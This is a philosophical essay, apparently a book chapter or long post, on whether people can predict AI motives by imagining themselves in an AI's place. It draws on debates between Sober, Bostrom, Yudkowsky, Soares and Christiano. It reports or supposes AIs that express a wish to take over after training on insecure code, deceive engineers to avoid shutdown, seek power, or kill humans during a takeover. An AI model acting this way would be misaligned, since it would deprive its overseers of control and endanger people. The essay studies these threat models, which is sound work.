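
Not knowing whether there is a link is different from knowing that there isn't one. Sober points out that "these two minds are unrelated" is a factual claim that needs support just as much as "these two minds are alike". Someone who has no idea either way, and so gives q a value of 0.5, should put the chance at 58 per cent. So your reaction is usually some evidence about an AI, but 58 per cent is close to guessing, and it would be reckless to trust an AI with anything important on that basis.

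The probability is 1/2 because there are two options and no reason to favour either. With a hundred options, it would be 1/100. As with counting arguments, the number depends on how we divide up the possibilities. But if there is no link between you and the AI, learning what you would do doesn't change the probability, however we divide them.

### A prediction without support can still be true

Suppose you would hit back if somebody punched you, and you conclude that an AI would too. If nothing links your temper to the AI's behaviour, you have no good reason to believe this. Your conclusion might still be true, for example if the AI hit back because it had read that people do, but you would then be right for a reason unrelated to your anger.

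"I would hit back, so the AI won't" is no better justified than "I would hit back, so the AI will." To infer that an AI will do the opposite of what you would do, you need evidence that its behavior is negatively related to yours. Dawes describes a 1987 study by Hoch in which business students predicted how consumers would answer a survey. The students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers', so a student who knew this could have done better by predicting the opposite of his own answers. Nobody has shown a general negative link between humans and AIs.

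Psychologists who study animals have faced a similar temptation to turn caution into a prediction. Over a century ago, C. Lloyd Morgan told them never to explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental ability if a "lower" one would do. Sober objects that this rule makes it rarer to credit animals with abilities they lack, but makes the opposite mistake more common. A rule that AIs are never like us would have the same defect. Step 4 is only a warning that your own reactions are poor evidence, so it leaves open whether AIs are like us.

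Predictions made without warrant are usually false if they are specific. The magazine illustrator picked one act from the enormous number that his giant insect might perform, so he was almost certainly wrong. A rival who predicts, on equally little evidence, that the insect will ignore the woman and build a nest is almost certainly wrong for the same reason.

### Humans who could not predict one another

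To test whether step 4 needs the weak premise, suppose humans were so varied that empathic inference often failed among them. Let r be the chance that another human chooses as you do, which was 2/3 in the example. The chance that an AI chooses as you do is then 1/2 + q(r − 1/2).

| Chance that another human chooses as you do (r) | AI with q = 0.1 | AI with q = 0.5 | AI with q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
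| 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.725 | 0.905 |
| 2/3 | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Every figure for the AI falls as humans become more varied. At an r of 1/2, your reaction would be no guide to other people's reactions or to an AI's, however likely the AI was to be humanlike. So if humans were much less alike than Bostrom thinks, the case for trusting empathic inference with AI would be weaker. Step 4 would still be true even though step 2, the claim that humans are alike, would be false.

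Human likeness matters for a different reason. We trust empathic inference because it works on the people around us every day, and the weak premise is supposed to explain why it works there and might not work elsewhere. But closeness in mind design space doesn't explain this success very well. Sober is usually thirsty when he drinks water, and it seems sensible for him to conclude that thirst makes other people drink. He also walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, but it would be silly to conclude that everyone else on the street is there for the same reason. People are equally close together in mind design space in both cases. The first inference is better because humans inherited thirst from common ancestors, while nothing has given them all a craving for spicy food at noon.

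A common cause, something that shaped us both, is therefore what makes your reaction informative about mine. Shared ancestry is one example, and Sober gives others. Children are more likely to speak Korean if their parents do, although there is no gene for speaking Korean. Students who resemble their teacher will also resemble one another. If flu is spreading in your town and you have it, that is evidence that your neighbour has it too.

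This suggests restating the premise in terms of common causes. Empathic inference works among humans, as far as it does, because the same causes shaped their minds, and we cannot rely on it for an AI unless we have reason to think that those causes, or others with the same effect, shaped the AI too. This version doesn't mention mind design space, so we don't have to choose a comparison class or decide what a "typical" possible mind is. The strong premise becomes one proposal about the common cause, namely that it is shared genes for complex adaptations. If that proposal failed, upbringing and simpler genetic similarities could still be common causes.

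The drawback is that we can no longer settle the question for AI as a whole. We have to ask about each kind of AI and each kind of reaction, because a reaction is evidence only about minds affected by the same cause. The economist Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* treats tasting an unfamiliar food as a small experiment on your own culture or species. If you recoil because the food is bitter, you might expect most humans to do the same. If you enjoy it because it reminds you of your grandmother's cheese, you should probably expect agreement only from people who grew up near her.

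People seem to make some allowance for this already. Krueger and Clement report an earlier experiment in which people generalised too readily from themselves to the general public and to their own sex, but not to groups they didn't belong to. It is unclear whether people treat a chatbot that writes fluent English as one of their own group.

### A copied brain, an alien and natural selection

For a human brain copied into a computer, the common cause is the person whose brain was scanned. If the copying preserved that person's reactions with a probability of 0.95, the chance that the copy would choose as you do would be about 66 per cent, only slightly lower than for the next human you meet. "We cannot rely on empathic inference for AI" is therefore false if it refers to every possible AI.

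Sober gives a reason for caution even here. When two creatures behave alike but have different physical machinery, the second creature's machinery may give it the same mental state in a different way, or may produce the behaviour without that state. The copy has different machinery, but engineers would have designed it to preserve the workings of the original brain, which is a much better reason to expect the same mental states than similar behaviour alone.

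An alien that evolved on another planet shares no ancestors with us. Sober speculates that inferring its mental states from our own would have "no justification at all", and that we would have to work from its behaviour alone. But Bostrom would not be surprised if it had some familiar motives. They disagree less than it seems, because Bostrom reasons from what evolution tends to produce, which he could do without consulting his own feelings.

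But Sober probably goes too far. Shipbuilders working independently could all have learned to make pointed bows, because water resists every ship in the same way. Similarly, natural selection may have worked on the alien much as it worked on us, so your fear of being eaten is some evidence of how selection shapes prey. The evidence is weaker for arbitrary traits, such as the shape of a smile.

Natural selection has no ancestors and no upbringing. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* describes it as the only truly alien intelligence on Earth, which feels neither joy nor anger and yet builds complex machinery. Here q is as near to zero as it ever gets. The biologists who asked what they would do in its position had no warrant for their predictions. The predictions were also false, but it took evidence about real animals to show that. By contrast, an engineer who asks how she would shape a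 wing may predict quite well what selection has done to birds. She relies on the properties of air, which are the same for her and the bird, and not on her own wishes.

Reasoning from a problem and reasoning from your feelings can also lead to different predictions about AI. If you imagine being a program that somebody is about to delete, you will probably imagine dread. Bostrom also expects most capable agents to have a reason to keep existing, but he adds that a program that can easily copy itself may not care much about the survival of any one copy. It would have more reason to make sure that some program with its goals survived. Humans, he notes, often let their goals drift and seem happy to do so. Empathy would therefore lead you to expect the program to protect itself and be relaxed about its goals, when it may have more reason to protect its goals than itself.

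### A model that learned from human writing

The best objection to step 4 is that training on human text partly restores the common cause. In 2000, Sober doubted that we could infer anything about computers from our own case, because we share no ancestors with them and build them to behave in certain ways. But he accepted that learning, like inheritance, can make minds similar. If students of the same teacher grow alike, a language model trained on text by millions of people may grow to resemble those people.

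Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They write that to predict how a story or a web forum argument will continue, a model has to represent the beliefs and desires of the people in it, so it learns to simulate many characters. Further training then picks out and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They conclude that it is useful to reason about the Assistant as if it were a person.

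Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code when people asked for help with simple tasks. The model began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Writing faulty code doesn't require such a wish, but a programmer who secretly planted flaws in your software might well be malicious in other ways. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, as we would expect if the model had been learning what sort of character it was playing. Marks and colleagues were explaining results that already existed, which is easier than predicting new ones. They also report that Google's Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with a difficult programming task, and some of Gemini's emotional responses seem to get in the way of the work.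 Someone who imagined being stuck on the same task would have expected the distress.

So q is much higher for language models than for a mind picked at random, at least for reactions that show up in writing. The objection seriously weakens step 4 as a claim about all AI.

The reply is that people's writing is only part of what shaped them, and a model can learn the writing without the rest. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". You would have used the same words, so empathic inference predicts the answer. But you would have been describing a craving you have, and Claude has no body to crave sugar with. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. If you had written that message, you would have been planning to turn up, which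 the model could not do.

Sober's account of animals helps explain the gap. When two related species inherit the same behaviour from a common ancestor, it is simpler to suppose that they also inherited one mechanism for producing it than that two mechanisms evolved separately. But some ants make slaves, as humans have done, and the ants didn't inherit the practice from an ancestor they share with us, so we have no reason to credit them with a slave owner's motives. A language model also acquired its humanlike sentences without inheriting the mechanism behind ours. Companies train it directly to produce them, so it would produce similar ones whether or not anything like our feelings lay behind them. Text is a common cause of what people and models write, but much less clearly of what they want.

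Not everything in the text a model learns from makes it more like you. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a thought for Claude Opus 4, saying that it must not reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by saying that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training had given it any such goal, and suspect that it was drawing on familiar stories about dangerous AIs. You would be very unlikely to give that answer about yourself, but you could have predicted the model's answer if you knew the stories.

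There may also be more to the model than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a character, but risky to attribute them to the underlying network. On one view, the network produces the Assistant but has no purposes of its own. On another, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and imagining yourself as the Assistant would then be like judging an actor by the part he plays. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the character explains.

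The value of q may also fall as conditions change. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the worry that a model might behave well in familiar situations but have alien drives that lead to catastrophe once it becomes more powerful or meets something very unlike its training. It takes the worry seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. Empathic inference becomes harder in such conditions. People have written a lot about being frustrated with programming, so your own reaction is a reasonable place to start in predicting how a model will sound after its tenth failed attempt to fix a program. It is less help in predicting what a far more capable system would do with a million copies of itself, because neither you nor anyone whose writing it learned from has been in that position.

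## Whether the weak premise predicts an indifferent AI

Nobody has been a very capable system with a million copies of itself, so we can't work out what such a system would do by imagining ourselves in its place. It might care about people, hate them, or be indifferent to them. Step 5 of the alien-AI argument is the claim that an AI will probably lack human motives and be indifferent to us.

### Four claims about caring

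"The AI won't care about us" can mean at least four things, and some need much more support than others.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI is not bound to care about us | The orthogonality thesis, with some help from the weak premise |
| An AI will probably not care about us as humans do | A location premise about what the AIs that people build will want |
| An AI will not care about us at all | A reason why not even a slight concern would get in |
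| We can be confident that it will not care at all | Strong evidence for each of the other premises |

The weak premise helps to show that an AI is not bound to care about others, because it answers the objection that intelligence may bring caring with it. The evidence for that objection comes from humans, the only highly intelligent species we have met, who care about others at least a little. If humans lie close together in mind design space, eight billion of us are not much better evidence about other minds than one of us would be, just as asking every member of one family would teach us little about a country's politics.

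The argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which allows for a brilliant mind with no concern for anyone. Bostrom illustrates the thesis with an imaginary man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. A mind could ignore human suffering in the same way and plan just as well. Bostrom adds that this could be true even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because an AI might plan superbly but be unable to fully understand those truths.

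Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played at that level without the desire to win that usually drives human players. The *If Anyone Builds It* website points out that a rising young player who lost that desire entirely would be crippled as a competitor.

However, this doesn't tell us how likely an uncaring AI is. In 2016, Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which part of the case for worrying about AI he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is automatically nice, including us. He said the argument needs the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. Yudkowsky agreed that mere possibility means nothing and only probabilities matter.

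To say that an AI will *probably* not care as humans do, we need a location premise. Even then, the AI might still care in a different way. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to own paperclips. They wouldn't hurt a neighbour to get more wire, because they also give some weight to what the neighbour wants. An AI's goals could be as odd as theirs without making it indifferent to us.

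"An AI will not care at all" is a stronger claim, because even slight concern would make it false. If the claim covers every possible AI, an accurate copy of a kind person's brain would refute it, and it is the kind of generalisation that Yudkowsky warned against in his 2008 essay. A defender can limit the claim to the AIs that people will actually build, but then needs evidence about how people build them.

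In the draft of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the enormous space of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". If so, we can't argue that an AI will be kind because we would be. But, as with the magazine cover, this doesn't justify a different prediction.

### Why Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares expected indifference

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote the best-known line on the subject, that the AI neither hates nor loves you but could use the atoms in your body for something else. This describes an indifferent AI, but we still need a reason to expect one.

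Yudkowsky argues in the chapter that people could cause a global catastrophe through ignorance. Few would press a button they knew would cause one, but they might press it if they thought it did something else. Researchers could pile up working algorithms without understanding why they work, and still vaguely expect the result to be friendly. He writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, as long as you know that you don't know. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI will be kind, but it's an argument for indifference only if an AI will have no concern for people unless somebody knows how to put it there.

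Bostrom's remark that it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human values fills part of this gap. The remark is most plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, because they can describe counting in a few lines, but nobody has managed to write down everything that humans value. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down something like a goal when they gave it a fairly simple way of scoring positions. But nobody writes down a language model's goals. Companies train it on human text and then on what people approve of, so the easiest goals to build are the ones this training tends to produce. It isn't obvious that the goal of counting sand would be easier to train into a language model than the goal of being helpful.

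In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base a better argument on how training works. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, but it did not make people who want as many descendants as possible. Our ancestors' desires for rich food and sex usually led to children in their environment, but we can now satisfy those desires without having children, by eating ice cream and using condoms. Training might similarly give an AI whatever desires happened to produce answers that people liked. Once the AI had more power, it might find ways to satisfy those desires that had nothing to do with our welfare.

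This argument would be just as good if mind design space were small, because it depends only on how loosely training controls what an AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject bad arguments for their own side. The *If Anyone Builds It* website rejects the idea that AIs will turn on us because they resent unpaid work, since that assumes a humanlike emotion. It recommends looking at how people make an AI and how the AI behaves, and concludes that the AI is "much more likely to be indifferent to humanity" than to hate us or misunderstand us.

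One reader asked Soares why today's language models, which seem to care about people more than a little, aren't significant evidence against his view. He replied that they show some understanding of human values, but that being able to predict how a caring person sounds is not much evidence of caring. He has a point, but the same reasoning makes it hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it cares, which is a problem for anyone who wants to be confident that it doesn't.

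The comparison with evolution is better evidence that AIs won't care as we do than that they won't care at all. People who use condoms haven't become indifferent to children. Many have one or two and love them, and some adopt children who carry none of their genes. Selection fell far short of making people want to spread their genes, but they still ended up with many related desires. If training AIs to please people went wrong in the same way, the AIs might end up with distorted desires about people rather than indifference to them, and those desires could still be terrible for us.

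### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to us would not leave us alone if it had a use for more resources, even though most of us leave pebbles on a beach alone. By a figure he admits he hadn't checked for years, burning the plants and animals in a square metre of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. There is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, but the AI could take both. If it enclosed the sun to collect all its light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI wanted nothing from us. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of us early.

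When a reader points out that humans haven't killed all the cows, Soares answers that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. He accepts that an AI that liked having humans around would spare us too, but thinks nobody knows how to make one.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI takeover would be reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance at about 50 per cent, not 99. He guessed that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing us. Keeping the Earth fit for humans might delay the AI's expansion by something like a month. If the resources within its reach shrink evenly to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would reduce them by about one part in 120 billion.

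Christiano compares this with what people spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and we spend much more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of us don't believe in. So even a tiny preference for keeping us alive, or for killing us, would matter more than the energy in our bodies. An AI would accept the delay in the toy calculation if it were willing to give up a billionth of its resources for us, but not if it would give up only a trillionth. Christiano argues that we need to know whether the AI would have a preference of this size, and Soares's argument leaves this out.

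Soares agreed that it left this out. He added a sentence at the top of the post clarifying that it was about a truly indifferent AI, and said that whether AIs are unlikely to care needs a separate argument. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but didn't count being replaced by an improved imitation as survival. He also said he wasn't arguing with high confidence that humanity would get no future at all, since we might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

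An AI that didn't care about us might also spare us as part of a bargain. Soares argued against relying on this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Suppose you have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips, and you offer to release it if it leaves you half the universe. You study its code and decide there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word. You let it out, because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than whatever the next AI would leave you. But an AI that planned to cheat would have looked the same to you, so you would have released it too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one. Your offer rewards honesty only if you can tell an honest AI from a dishonest one, and Soares suspects that anyone who could do that could build a friendly AI instead.

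Christiano thinks arguments for cooperation become much stronger when the AI would have to give up only a tiny amount. For example, humans who kept control of their AIs could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had taken control, and reward the ones that treated humans kindly. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to be kind. Soares finds arguments of this kind implausible, and nobody can test them yet.

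### Caring a little

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares replies to people who ask why AIs should have our values and not their own. He says he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. But the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is itself one of our values, and other minds needn't share it. If we are fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, that doesn't make her fond of us.

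This supports the claim that an AI won't necessarily care, which Christiano didn't dispute. He objected to the suggestion, which he found in Soares's and Yudkowsky's other writing, that AIs will almost certainly have no kindness. By kindness he meant wanting, even slightly, whatever weak creatures exist to get what *they* want. He thought humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on this. Humans are our only example of a smart mind, so he found it striking that anyone could be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

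The weak premise makes this example weaker evidence, but it still counts. If humans are all close neighbours, billions of kind people are something like a single draw from an urn. But one draw can still shift our estimate a lot if the next comes from the same urn, as it did in the earlier calculation. In Soares's similar summary of Christiano's argument, having seen kindness arise once, we might start with about a 50 per cent chance that it will arise again. On this view, peculiarities of human history could lower that to perhaps 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

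An obvious reply is that every species will pick out its own quirks after the fact and assume that they are common. Christiano agreed that this would be a problem if the argument were that humans like art, so AIs probably will too. But he thinks kindness is a fair example, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it.

Christiano also discussed Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that human kindness was an accident. Yudkowsky had listed roughly ten causes, including that our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom, lived among allies, and used empathy to model one another. Christiano took him to mean that kindness involved so many accidents that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being nice, and AIs made by machine learning practically none.

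Whether a long list of causes makes kindness rare depends on how they combine. Suppose there are ten independent causes, each with a 50 per cent chance of being present in some other kind of mind. If kindness needs all ten, the chance is 0.5^10, or one in 1,024. If any one is enough for a little kindness, the chance is 1,023 in 1,024. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's causes looked more like separate contributions than like requirements that must all be met. That seems the better reading, since they are causes of only a small amount of kindness. However, the 50 per cent figure is invented, and some of the causes may be impossible in an AI.

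AI training may also produce kindness in its own way. Companies train AIs to imitate people who are often kind, and train them in settings that reward treating people well. Yudkowsky expects this to give AIs goals that diverge from what the training rewarded, much as evolution selected for reproduction but left humans wanting ice cream and condoms. Christiano replied that similar and apparently weaker pressures left humans with real kindness, so we need a reason to expect such a different outcome for AI.

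In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares gives a reason why an AI might not care about us. People are quite good at spotting someone who wants to make a deal but doesn't care about them, and those who don't care do worse as a result. So our ancestors benefited from caring in a way that others could check. An AI that learned to *look* caring to people who couldn't check might get the same benefits without caring. But Soares allows that if this sort of caring turned out to be fairly easy to instil, an AI might share our broad goodwill but not our taste in art or jokes.

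The reason Christiano found compelling concerns timing. Evolution shaped our motives while our ancestors were not yet smart enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them. We keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so if kindness were a serious liability in training, the AI would eventually lose it. He thinks this applies only if training punishes kindness, which it presumably doesn't for most current uses.

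Even a slightly caring AI might not care about us in a way we would like. Soares said that he might spend $5 to satisfy the wishes of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. One commenter said that he would give a large part of what he owned to end factory farming, but that a future with no chickens wouldn't bother him. Another asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of enjoyment at its enemies' suffering. Christiano replied to Soares that people who want to help others usually ask what those others want, and stop if they object to being killed.

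By the end, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with more or less random motives would keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred. He wasn't sure he would put more than 90 per cent on his own view that people would end up dead.

### Multiplying the premises

Most people who forecast an indifferent AI also expect it to pursue goals of its own. A pocket calculator is indifferent to our welfare too, but nobody fears it, because it has no goals. So the forecast has at least three premises: that very capable AIs will pursue goals of their own, that training won't give them a humanlike concern for people, and that they won't acquire even a slight concern in some other way. If the three are independent and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

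| Probability of each premise | Three independent premises | Five independent premises |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, you would need to be a little over 98 per cent sure of each of three premises. Few claims about how future AIs will work are that well supported.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, questions several of the premises. She begins with reasons to expect AIs to have goals. People will pay for AIs that pursue goals, training may produce such AIs even when nobody intends it to, and there are theoretical arguments that an AI with somewhat muddled goals will come to pursue them more consistently. Grace replies that "goal-directedness" is a vague idea, and that AIs need not develop goals fundamentally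 opposed to human values. She also argues that humans don't dominate the Earth through individual intelligence alone, so an AI smarter than any one of us might still not overpower us. She concludes that catastrophe is not overwhelmingly likely, though she remains uncertain.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered Grace point by point. They thought the gap between human and AI values could be larger than people commonly admit, and they listed questions that need more research before anyone can settle the dispute. If that research is needed, the 80 per cent row of the table is more appropriate than the 98 per cent row.

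Yudkowsky has been much more confident than that. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in getting the chance that the AI kills everybody below near-certainty. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a critic of his book with Soares accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but writes that the argument for Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 per cent "does not stand up to scrutiny". The critic also worries that overconfidence has made the whole problem less credible.

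According to the same critic, the book's core argument starts from the claim that we can't predict what AI systems will do. On its own, this claim should make us less sure of any particular outcome, including indifference. It supports a confident forecast only if nearly all the things an unpredictable AI might do are bad for us. Showing that requires a counting argument, which again raises the problem of which distribution to use.

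Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people in the other direction. A reader commenting on Caplan's article gave each of Yudkowsky's four premises a 50 per cent chance, multiplied them to get about 6 per cent, and concluded that we've "probably got nothing to worry about". If he had split the same argument into ten premises and given each 50 per cent, he would have got about 0.1 per cent without learning anything new about AI.

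His calculation has two weaknesses, which also apply to the table. One is that the premises may be related. If three premises are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the premises are all false in the same cases, and 40 per cent if no two are ever false in the same case. For example, if training turns out to control an AI's motives poorly, both humanlike concern and slight concern may become less likely.

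The conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that all three premises are true, and a 30 per cent chance that AIs will be indifferent if at least one is false. The chance of indifference is then 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.3, or about 66 per cent. Someone who wants to be confident that AIs won't be indifferent also needs a reason to think that indifference is unlikely even if a premise is false.

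The numerical estimates in these arguments differ widely. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* at first thought that a takeover by a misaligned AI had a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people. He later reduced this to about 20 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that more than half would die. These figures, like Christiano's, are judgements rather than measurements. Another commenter argued that people should not exaggerate the risk, just as climate activists should not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. The case for worrying doesn't depend on near-certainty, because even a 20 per cent chance of killing nearly everyone would be an extraordinary risk to accept.

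### Danger without indifference

An AI could be dangerous even if it cared about us. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain goals, called convergent instrumental goals, because they are useful for achieving almost any final goal. The most familiar is staying in existence, which is useful because an AI can't do much for its final goal once somebody switches it off. In his challenge to Caplan, Yudkowsky lists others, including that an AI would improve itself, perfect its technology, gain control of resources and persuade its programmers that it is friendly. Caplan accepted this part of the argument.

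The thesis doesn't claim that AIs have human drives. Bostrom compares convergent goals with filling in a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but most people have a reason to, because they will have trouble with nearly everything else they want if they don't.

An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants to rid the world of malaria would both do better with more electricity and more computers, and both would do worse if their engineers shut them down. The second AI may care about people a great deal rather than being indifferent to them. But nobody could control it if it worked out that a week's shutdown would mean thousands more deaths and deceived its engineers to prevent the shutdown.

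Bostrom's thesis is only that convergent goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends some way into the future, so an AI that wanted only to finish tonight's crossword would have little reason to resist a shutdown tomorrow. He also says that an agent may sometimes have a good reason to change its goals. If other agents could inspect them, for example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Even an agent with a reason to gain power may not have a workable plan for doing so.

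Convergent goals also affect how much a little kindness would protect us. An AI without rivals would lose almost nothing by keeping the Earth habitable. But Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which each has to develop quickly or take resources from people to win. If sparing us delayed an AI by a month, and that delay raised its chance of losing everything by one percentage point, it would lose about a hundredth of its resources on average. That is roughly a billion times as much as it would lose without a conflict. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of its resources for us would therefore spare us if it had no rivals, but not during such a conflict.

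He thinks two other causes are more likely than complete indifference. Weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for instance by carrying out threats, because they had no easier way to make sure humans weren't a danger to them. And an AI might have preferences that conflict with our survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or not liking humans very much.

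Caring about welfare in general might not protect us either. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could in theory have a reason to replace us with something that produced more happiness from the same atoms. He distinguishes this concern for total happiness from niceness, which gives weight to what existing people want, including their wish not to be killed.

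An AI could be dangerous without alien motives. An accurate copy of an ambitious general's brain would be well inside the human range, and it might be devoted to the general's family and old regiment. It could still decide that taking over the power station was the safest way to avoid being switched off.

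## Whether the weak premise gives humans shared values

The copy of the ambitious general has a fully human mind, and we still wouldn't want it in charge of the power station. But some people hope that humans share a morality despite their disagreements, or would come to share one if they thought for long enough. If so, an AI could serve everybody by serving that morality.

### Davis's objection

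In a June 2008 comment on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Z. M. Davis guessed that Yudkowsky would use the essay to argue that humans share a more or less objective morality. Davis objected in advance that humans may be virtually alike compared with the vast range of possible minds and still vary enormously by human standards. Yudkowsky replied, "that's not what this is a dependency for", meaning that he did not intend the essay as a step towards arguing for a shared morality.

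A month later he posted a series of essays about morality, including *The Meaning of Right* and *Changing Your Metaethics*, and at least four of them link back to the essay on unity. So he evidently thought human likeness had some bearing on morality. But the genetic argument can't show that people agree, because two people with the same machinery for anger can be angry about opposite things, such as a ban on abortion and its repeal.

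Davis also thought that whatever everyone has in common must be irrelevant to moral disputes. Davis reasoned that you can hardly tell a woman her moral view is wrong because it is contrary to human nature, since no human could hold it if it were. But people can hold a moral view because of a factual mistake. Suppose a schoolmaster beats children because he believes it makes them cleverer, though he dislikes pointless suffering as much as his critics do. That shared dislike would count against his view if he learned that beating doesn't make children cleverer. So what people have in common could matter a great deal to the views they would hold if they knew more.

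### What people would want if they knew more

Four years before Davis's comment, Yudkowsky asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) what a superintelligent AI should do if its makers could get it to do anything they chose. He proposed that it should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where people's wishes agreed. He used "volition" to mean what a person would want, as opposed to what the person asks for. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B.

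Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting what he would wish if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had grown up further together with other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that Fred hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and the AI predicts that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

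The AI would then look for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition from others. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He soon had doubts about building these particular rules in from the start.

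The proposal doesn't assume that humans agree. Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI finds nothing that humanity wants in this sense, it should stop rather than force an answer. But he gave reasons to expect some agreement. People who disagree because of a factual mistake should agree once they know the facts, and people who quarrel because of impulses they wish they didn't have should quarrel less without those impulses. He also argued that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

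Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would be after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't hurt the voters themselves. He doubted that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his evidence "worthless reasoning" because it was only an impression. He refused to rig the procedure to prevent this result, since the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

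His explanation of why programmers shouldn't give an AI a list of commandments relies more clearly on human likeness. A human student can follow "do not steal" because he already has hundreds of human drives that help him see what the rule is for. An AI without those drives would have only the words, and even if it somehow acquired accurate versions of ten human drives out of 245, it would ignore the other 235.

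The weak premise gives good reason to think that humans can understand each other's values. People on opposite sides of a moral dispute usually understand what the other side is talking about, which they could not count on with a mind drawn at random from mind design space. But understanding each other does not guarantee compatible goals. Two sisters who both love their late mother's house may each want to live in it alone.

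The weak premise also makes it more plausible that humans would reject the same outcomes than that they share goals. Yudkowsky is surely right that his hunter-gatherer Fred, who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems, wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Nearly everyone would agree with Fred, but it is much harder to find a use for the solar system that nearly everyone would choose.

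### Slightly wrong values

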